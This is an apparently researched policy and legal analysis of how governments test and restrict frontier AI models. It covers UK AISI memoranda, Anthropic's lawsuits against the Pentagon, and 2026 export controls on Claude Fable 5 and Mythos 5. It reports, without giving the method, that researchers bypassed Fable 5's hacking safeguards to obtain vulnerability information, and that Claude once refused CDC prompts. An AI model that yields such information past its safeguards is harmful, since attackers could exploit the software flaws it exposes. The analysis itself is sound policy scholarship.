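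Google DeepMind made the most specific promise, in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). The company will give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" and share information about new security risks, economic effects and signs that AI progress is accelerating. The agreement lasts 36 months.

None of the three documents mentions access before release, model versions without safeguards or the publication of results. They refer to existing partnerships with the institute, so the detailed terms of testing must be somewhere else. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, for instance, announced a separate research memorandum that builds on two years of collaboration and provides for shared data and joint publications. The British documents can therefore be public partly because they omit the terms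 a company would most want to keep private.

All three memoranda exclude legal enforcement. Anthropic's and OpenAI's are "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". Google's wording is almost the same but also covers future agreements. If Google stopped giving the institute access, the government could complain but could not sue to enforce the memorandum, and an outsider would have even weaker grounds to sue.

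Most of the text is about economic growth and public services. Google will explore offering a version of its Gemini model to government departments and seek to develop another based on the national curriculum for England. Anthropic won a contract to help build an assistant for the government's website, GOV.UK, and describes that work as building on its memorandum. Quinn's *UK Gov Deepens AI Ties With Google in DeepMind Deal* calls the country's ties to Google controversial. A department that hopes to use a company's products might hesitate to publish an embarrassing test result.

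The Google memorandum partly addresses this concern. Under it, taking part "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google in competition for government contracts, and neither side intends to do anything that could create an organizational conflict of interest in procurement. These terms protect rival bidders more than testers, since they do not prevent ministers from pressuring the institute.

The Google memorandum appeared less than four months after members of Parliament signed PauseAI's letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had given to the institute only after its public release. The memorandum does not settle their complaint about disclosure, and "priority" access could still begin after a model's release.

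### Does confidentiality buy access?

Officials and companies have a serious argument for secrecy. Testing is voluntary, so a company that expects officials to publish its model's weaknesses may show them less or stop cooperating. The best testing also requires the most sensitive information. Anthropic concluded from its work with the two governments that testers with deeper access to its systems could find more sophisticated weaknesses. Giving that access reveals how its defenses work, which would interest both competitors and attackers. Publishing a detailed account of an unrepaired weakness would also show attackers how to exploit it.

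Past publications by testers and companies suggest that they can avoid much of this harm. Anthropic and OpenAI both renewed their agreements after the 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 came out. In 2025, both companies described weaknesses that government testers had found, after dealing with them. The Kimi K3 report gives average scores for the strongest US models without naming them in its text. These averages show how dangerous the models could be but would not help anyone attack a network.

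This evidence has limits. Companies and officials chose what to publish, so the reports they withheld may have been riskier to release. Anthropic and OpenAI may have renewed their agreements for other reasons, such as staying on good terms with the government. It would also be hard to trace an attack to a published test.

Jake Taylor, CAISI's founding director, argued in an essay cited in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026) that the government should create public, standardized testing tools, and that trusted, independent standards matter more than any risk from disclosure. However, developers can train their models on public tests, which makes the scores misleading. CAISI uses both public and private tests, and could publish its methods without releasing every question. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly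 argues that people need verifiable evidence and should not have to rely entirely on faith in institutions.

The case for secrecy is strongest for unreleased models, descriptions of defenses, and unfixed weaknesses. It is much weaker for the length of a testing period, a list of the released models CAISI has examined, or the rules on who may block a report. A company could disclose all of these without revealing how its model works. NIST has already announced that developers remove safeguards for testing, a fact that is probably more sensitive than the number of days testers get.

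The need to attract companies does not explain the reported order of June 2026 either. The order came from the government, and the accounts of it do not mention any company asking for secrecy. By August OpenAI, whose models the center tests, was urging policymakers to give the center more money and support. National security could still justify withholding some results, but NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's job as leading unclassified evaluations.

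## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's talks with the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, led to two lawsuits, while no lawsuit over the testing memoranda is publicly known. The two cases are the clearest example so far of what an AI company can contest in court when negotiations with the government fail. By December 2026, one court had ruled mostly for Anthropic and another for the government.

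### The limits Anthropic kept

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than the one for commercial customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

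In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions for a new deployment and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

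In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include the "lawful use" clause. He argued that elected leaders and the military should decide how to fight within the law, and that a supplier with its own limits would hold a veto over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had suggested in December that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request an exception. He thought that needing the company's approval would add significant risk to operations. A safeguard had also interfered with government work in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

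### The ban, the order to contractors and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defense work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

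The next afternoon President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to make the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred a firm selling boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounts.

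Michael wrote a four-page risk memo afterwards, on March 2, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. Hegseth used Section 3252 of the defense code, which lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from procurement for national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which gives agencies a similar power. Anthropic received notice on March 4, the same day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

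*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company notified of an exclusion under the 2018 act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, one in that court and one in the federal district court in San Francisco for its remaining claims.

### The ruling in San Francisco

Judge Rita Lin suspended the ban, the order to contractors and the section 3252 designation on March 26, and ruled for Anthropic on most of the claims on August 27. She called the government's record "slim". Michael's memo was the only analysis behind the designation, and it came after both social media posts.

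The memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government did not dispute this, but its lawyers argued that the company might hide something in a future version. According to *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff's (2026) live account of the July hearing, they reasoned that the military can take a rifle apart to check it but cannot do the same with an AI model, so it has to trust the supplier each time it installs a new model. The government said it had lost that trust because Anthropic refused the clause, one of its executives questioned Claude's use in a military operation, and the company took the dispute to the press.

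Lin answered that every advanced AI model is opaque, and that the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it. In her view, Anthropic stood out because it had asked questions and criticized the government in public. She also thought officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security, Michael had kept negotiating, and agencies were later working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

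Her rulings under the Administrative Procedure Act covered the order to contractors and the designation. The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority for the order, but argued that he could not have meant it literally and that a post on X was not final agency action. Lin disagreed, because the Secretary himself had issued it with immediate effect and never withdrawn it. An agency therefore cannot avoid review by announcing a decision informally.

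The designation failed on substance and procedure. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as covering secret acts, not open insistence on contract terms. The Secretary must also determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and tell Congress which alternatives he considered, but Hegseth's letters discussed none. Under the Pentagon's rules, its intelligence office should have written the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract.

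On the First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could then win by proving it would have done the same without the speech. The government argued that refusing a contract term is not speech, and that the refusal alone would have led to the same assessment of risk. Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" in a post, and Michael had written in a memo that the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

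The government also asked Lin to apply the more lenient test that courts use when the government acts as an employer or customer. She held that the test did not apply, because ordering other companies to boycott a supplier goes well beyond choosing whom to buy from. She also found that Anthropic would win under that test.

The due process claim arose because the government had labeled Anthropic a danger and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first telling it why. Lin saw no urgency that would excuse this, and thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the government's mistake about the company's access to installed models.

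The government won on some points. Lin rejected the claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and found that five agencies, including the Commerce Department, had taken only interim steps. The President was not a defendant, so she directed the relief at the agencies carrying out his order. She also emphasized that the Pentagon may buy AI from any supplier it chooses.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief for the government in the other case.

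### The ruling in Washington

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case, but it agreed to hear the case quickly. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as concluding that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May argument Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable"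 and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box".

The two courts disagree mainly about whether distrust of a supplier, combined with technology nobody can fully inspect, is enough to justify excluding that supplier. The statutes may explain part of this, since the 2018 act refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person" and section 3252 only to "an adversary". In its rehearing request, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

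The request, filed on October 13, was still undecided on November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018. The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has appealed her August decision.

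For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott. Anthropic has thus had more success contesting the punishments that went beyond its Pentagon contracts than contesting the loss of the Pentagon as a customer.

### When officials pressure a speaker's business partners

Officials can also try to silence someone by threatening the businesses that person depends on. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor letters listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating and mentioned its power to recommend prosecutions. The commission could not punish anyone itself, but police officers followed up on the letters and the distributor stopped selling the books. The publishers sued,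 though the distributor did not, and the Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship because people do not lightly ignore officials' "thinly veiled threats".

The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be lenient about unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. She had also sent insurers and banks guidance letters urging them to consider the risks to their reputations. The justices unanimously allowed the case to continue. Officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not use their regulatory power to coerce others into punishing the group's speech. To identify coercion, courts look at the official's wording and authority, whether the recipient took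 the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned consequences. Lin cited *Vullo* in rejecting the argument that a dispute over business dealings involves no speech.

Hegseth's order to contractors resembled both cases because it would have punished Anthropic through its customers. The pressure was easy to prove, since he had posted the order publicly.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard this becomes when officials work in private. Two states and five social media users alleged that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing to seek an injunction, so it did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. Standing requires an injury that is traceable to the defendant and that a court can remedy. The platforms had often removed similar posts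 for their own reasons, both before and during their contacts with officials, so the plaintiffs could not show that government pressure had caused particular removals or was likely to cause future ones.

If an AI company quietly changed its policies after a call from an official, users who challenged the change would have to show that the company acted because of the call and not for commercial reasons. The publishers in *Bantam* could show this because the commission had put its demands in writing and the distributor had acted on them.

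### What a quiet deal would have hidden

If Anthropic had accepted the clause on February 27, there would have been no designation to review. Michael might never have written his memo, and nobody outside the talks would have had an obvious way to challenge the result. The public could read Hegseth's January instruction but had no right to comment on it because the usual rulemaking procedure exempts contracts. To sue, an American worried about surveillance would have had to prove a personal injury from a use of Claude that the Pentagon would probably have kept secret.

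The same might have happened if the "very close" deal of early March had gone through. Lin thought the evidence plausibly suggested that officials would have quietly made a deal after punishing Anthropic in public. Even the formal designation was opaque until the company sued. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive the determination, dated March 3, until March 19, ten days after filing its cases. The government later put the entire record for the San Francisco case, including months of emails about the contract, on the public docket.

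OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic lost its place. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the agreement's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". There has been no lawsuit over that agreement, so there is no comparable record to check whether his criticism was fair.

Anthropic's record took time to obtain. Agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of the President's post, but the first injunction came 27 days later. In that time, a business partner replaced Claude with a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration contract, and more than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The injunction prevented most of that loss, so the estimate remains untested.

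Lin's final decision came 171 days after Anthropic sued, and the D.C. Circuit's came 200 days after. By then the Commerce Department had already imposed and lifted the controls set out in its June letter. The Pentagon was free to change suppliers throughout, and had planned to finish removing Claude by September 30, five days after the D.C. Circuit ruled.

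## The export-control letter to Anthropic

Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court, but it negotiated when the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The controls lasted eighteen days, and no court ruled on them. The department lifted them after Anthropic promised closer cooperation, but kept the option of restoring them.

### From release to shutdown in three days

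Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards could matter a great deal.

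Two people close to Anthropic said the government knew about the release in advance. One told Axios that the company had informed the government several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The other told Reuters, in a report carried by the Miami Herald, that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon told officials that its researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information about software vulnerabilities that the model should have withheld. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

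The two sides describe that Friday, June 12, differently. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. As Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, the White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked chief executive Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic instead described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. (Protect Democracy's brief attaches the 90-minute deadline to the letter, which came more than four hours after the call.)

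The disagreement bears on whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the problem first. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the department about this on June 18, and also asked whether officials had shown Anthropic the evidence, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence by the evening of June 12.

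The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes its main terms. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a license to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person anywhere, and it risked criminal and civil penalties for doing so without one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

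### The two legal grounds

Companies normally check published export-control rules and lists to find out whether they need a license. With an is-informed letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, instead imposes a license requirement on a single company. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a proposal or public comments.

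Lutnick cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a license where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up serving the military intelligence services of countries including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS can announce the requirement in the Federal Register or tell the company individually, so Lutnick could have acted publicly under the same paragraph. Because BIS presumes that it will refuse any license application that follows, Anthropic had more to hope for from talks than from applying.

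He also cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which concerns emerging technologies that are essential to national security. According to FindLaw's text of the section, the Secretary may impose interim controls on a technology by telling a particular company that it needs an export license, so Congress clearly expected officials to use is-informed letters. But the power covers only technology that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a period for public notice and comment.

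The four House members asked whether the department had followed this process for the two models. At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the same interagency process as licenses, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review (S&P Global, 2026). Reviewing a license is separate from identifying an emerging technology, so his answer does not settle whether anyone had formally identified these models.

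Neither legal ground fully supports the letter. Section 744.22(b) lets BIS act alone, but only against risks from particular countries' military intelligence, whereas the letter applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a British hospital. Section 4817 is not limited to a list of countries, but it presupposes a public process. Citing both does not obviously give the department the power to control access worldwide.

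### Why lawyers called the letter new

If the letter treats an AI model itself as controlled technology, Mayer Brown thinks it would be the first time the department has done so. A January 2025 rule covered only model weights, and the Trump administration had already stopped enforcing it.

The distinction between a model's weights and access to the model is central to the legal argument. When someone uses Fable 5 over the internet, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer reaches the user. To control this access, the department has to treat using a model as an export.

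BIS had taken the opposite view of similar services, concluding in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that providing remote access to software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website at the end of June. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. That suggests many members thought BIS lacked this power, although Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt.

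The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States. Export law can apply to them because releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether answering a user's questions is a release. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access alone does not reveal technology. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

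One plausible reply for the government is that competitors can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay responds that an engineer can also laboriously reconstruct the source code of ordinary software from the finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

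The other reply concerns what the model writes. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, argued that this could cover answers that help someone build or run tools for a cyberattack. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick required a license for the models instead of for particular answers, and that he did not say which controlled items the answers would help to make. Rozenshtein, too, thought that a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards could not filter out the dangerous answers. The legal question therefore depended partly on how serious the bypass was, which the two sides disputed.

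The letter may still have been lawful. Rozenshtein thought it had at least a plausible legal framework, unlike the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that basis.

### The case for acting within hours

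An official who believed that the bypass had turned Fable 5 into an unrestricted Mythos 5 had good reason not to wait. Anthropic had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and every hour of delay would have given attackers more time to exploit the bypass. Publishing a proposal would have alerted them that a bypass existed. The government could reverse an unnecessary shutdown in days or weeks, but nobody could reverse a successful attack on a bank or power grid.

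Officials gave reporters further reasons. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), one said the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said the White House partly suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. It is unclear what evidence the government had. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks and that the company prohibits use of its products from within China.

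A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it. Senior officials described the letter as a last resort.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in a statute. It also disputed the facts, saying that in most cases the bypass had only led Fable 5 to point out vulnerabilities, and in one it had also produced code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tried the same demonstration on other models, and all of them succeeded, including Anthropic's much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 took little away from attackers.

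Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios after reading Amazon's report that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. Anthropic had shared the report with her, though, so she was not a randomly chosen reviewer.

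Kessler told the House committee that BIS had acted on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. When members asked who had done the analysis, he named CAISI, the department's testing center. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The two statements are hard to reconcile without seeing the evaluation. The four House members had asked in June for an explanation of the evaluation.

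Urgency could justify issuing the order the same day without consulting anyone. It is a weaker reason for withholding the explanation after Anthropic had switched the models off. It also does not explain why the department used a tool that applies only to foreigners, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else.

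The order's breadth also harmed security. Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the models, and Rozenshtein pointed out that they might include researchers needed to fix the fault. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute lost access to the models while evaluating them.

### How the controls ended

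Senior technical staff from Anthropic traveled to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday, June 15. Over the next two weeks the company trained a new classifier, a small automated system that screens requests, to recognize the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

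On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, saying he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. The letter also exempted foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. It did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

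Fable 5 still needed approval from the Pentagon and the National Security Agency, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon*. Kessler's account of the June 12 letter implies that the Commerce Department could impose the controls without the Pentagon's formal agreement, but it seems to have needed more agreement to lift them.

The department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. Lutnick announced this on X, citing BIS's evaluation of the risks the models "now presented". Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

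The public knows the three letters mainly through the press. Bloomberg obtained the first and published it on June 16, according to the Harvard essay. Journalists saw and quoted the other two.

### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick's June 30 letter tied the withdrawal to three commitments, which *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarized from a Reuters report. Anthropic published its own longer list the same day, explaining that some items reflected existing work with the government and others were new proposals.

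| Subject | Anthropic's post | Lutnick's letter, as Sobhan reported it |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Expanded early access to models and their safeguards, if a model materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security | Cooperation on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models |
| Bypasses and misuse | Quick investigation and notice of significant cases; new safeguards shared for testing; threat reports sent to officials before publication | Proactive detection and handling of security risks; reports of malicious activity |
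| Research | Dedicated staff and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing | None reported |
| Industry standards | Work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard | None reported |
| Consequence of a breach | None stated | The department may restore the controls |

Anthropic's list is more detailed but leaves the company more discretion. Its wording appears to let Anthropic decide which models materially advance the frontier and which bypasses are significant. The post includes no minimum testing period and no statement that Anthropic would hold back a model if government testers objected. Lutnick's commitment on future models could mean almost anything, depending on what the "protocols" contain.

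The post goes beyond the two governments' earlier testing arrangements in at least one respect, because government testers would receive a share of Anthropic's computing power as well as access to its models. The company also promised to join a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that agencies were setting up under Executive Order 14409.

### Who could enforce the promises

Only the Commerce Department has an obvious way to enforce the June 30 commitments, which is to bring the controls back. The criminal and civil penalties in the first letter were for providing the models without a license. The department has since withdrawn the license requirement, so breaking a commitment would not by itself lead to a fine. There is no sign of a contract on which the government could sue, and the FTC would have trouble with the commitments' vague wording, as it would with the White House pledges.

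OSHA's Cooperative Compliance Program also relied on restoring a threat, the certainty of an inspection. Losing its most advanced models worldwide would hurt Anthropic far more than an inspection hurt a factory. But OSHA had published its terms and applied them to thousands of employers, while Anthropic alone made these promises, after private talks.

The government promised little in return. Anthropic can point to no commitment that officials will warn it next time, give reasons, or let it fix a fault before they act. The withdrawal is also based on an assessment of current risk, which officials can revise.

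Section 744.22(b) does not limit how often BIS may inform the same company, so Lutnick could probably send a similar letter about the same models or later ones. Sobhan reported that Lutnick had reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed, even without a breach. The legal questions would still be unsettled, because the government withdrew the controls before a judge had to answer them.

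Another shutdown would have political consequences. Nolan described French and British politicians who saw the first one as proof that their countries depended too much on American AI. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Sen. Gillibrand's office, warned in August that developers might delay releases and customers might avoid building on American models if the government could restrict a model at any time under unpublished requirements. These consequences may make officials more reluctant to use the power again, but they do not give Anthropic or its customers any rights.

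### The customer that sued

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court. When asked about a customer's lawsuit, it pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter. Bove noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and open hostility with the government might have disrupted those plans. Anthropic may also have judged that talks would be faster, as they were.

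The customer was Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington on June 23. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the letter covered them directly. Legion asked the court to set the letter aside and said it would seek an order suspending the letter in the meantime. In the complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could not later recover ground lost to competitors.

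Legion needed standing to sue, which the social media users in *Murthy v. Missouri* lacked because they could not trace the platforms' decisions to officials. Legion's case for standing was much stronger because Anthropic had said publicly that it switched the models off only to comply with the letter, and a judge who set the letter aside would have removed the obstacle to switching them back on. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5.

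Legion alleged that the government had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act, an emergency powers law and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) allow. The larger obstacle to these arguments was section 4821 in govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, which exempts the department's export-control functions from the APA's notice-and-comment procedure and judicial review provisions, with two exceptions elsewhere in the statute.

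The provisions on judicial review include the rule against arbitrary decisions. Traders relied on them to challenge the withdrawal of PredictIt's no-action letter, and Anthropic relied on them in part of its case against the Pentagon. A company that receives an export letter without reasons can't use these provisions, so it lacks the most natural legal complaint about the missing reasons.

Judges can generally still hear a claim that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave them, though these claims are usually harder to win than an ordinary APA case. Legion's best argument was probably that using a model is not an export. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which the emergency powers law protects from government control. That argument may be stronger than it first appears, because section 4817 bars the Secretary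 from using its controls on technology that the same protection covers.

The APA exemption does not cover section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so people can still request the letters and the evaluation behind them, although the usual exemptions for secrets would apply. Section 4817 also requires a report to several congressional committees at least every 180 days on the controls imposed under it, so some members of Congress should learn more than the public.

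The exemption also weakens the argument that only a private letter could have been fast enough. Since the APA's comment requirement does not apply to export controls, the department could have published the same restriction on the evening of June 12 under section 744.22(b). It would have had to leave out details of the bypass, but the letter contained none. The department used a published rule when it tightened controls on Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips in November 2026.

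Legion dropped its suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. No judge decided whether a customer has standing to sue or whether the letter was lawful. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that every company building on American AI still faces the threat of arbitrary disruption.

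If Legion had continued, the government would probably have argued that the case was moot because no restriction remained. Courts sometimes continue a case when the defendant could easily resume its conduct, and Lutnick's statement that he might restore the controls would have supported continuing this one. But the controls could end long before a court reached the question. Anthropic's first injunction in the Pentagon dispute, which was quick for a court, took nine days longer than the export controls lasted.

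### GPT-5.6 and a restraint without an order

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. It had shown the government what the models could do and limited the first release at the government's request. It also told officials who the partners were. OpenAI described this as a "short-term step" towards a wider release within weeks while it helped the administration develop a repeatable process. GPT-5.6 became generally available on July 9.

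Most customers waited thirteen days for GPT-5.6 because of a government request, compared with eighteen days for Fable 5 because of an order. The disruption was smaller for OpenAI's customers because they did not lose a tool they were already using. But the government never had to cite a statute or identify a military-intelligence risk, and OpenAI needed no formal decision to end the arrangement.

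OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The company said that government control over access should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders.

It is unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse. Two weeks before the release, an administration official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration first. Another person familiar with the events called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if the companies did not follow the voluntary process under Executive Order 14409. A program backed by that threat might not count as voluntary under the standard the D.C. Circuit applied to OSHA.

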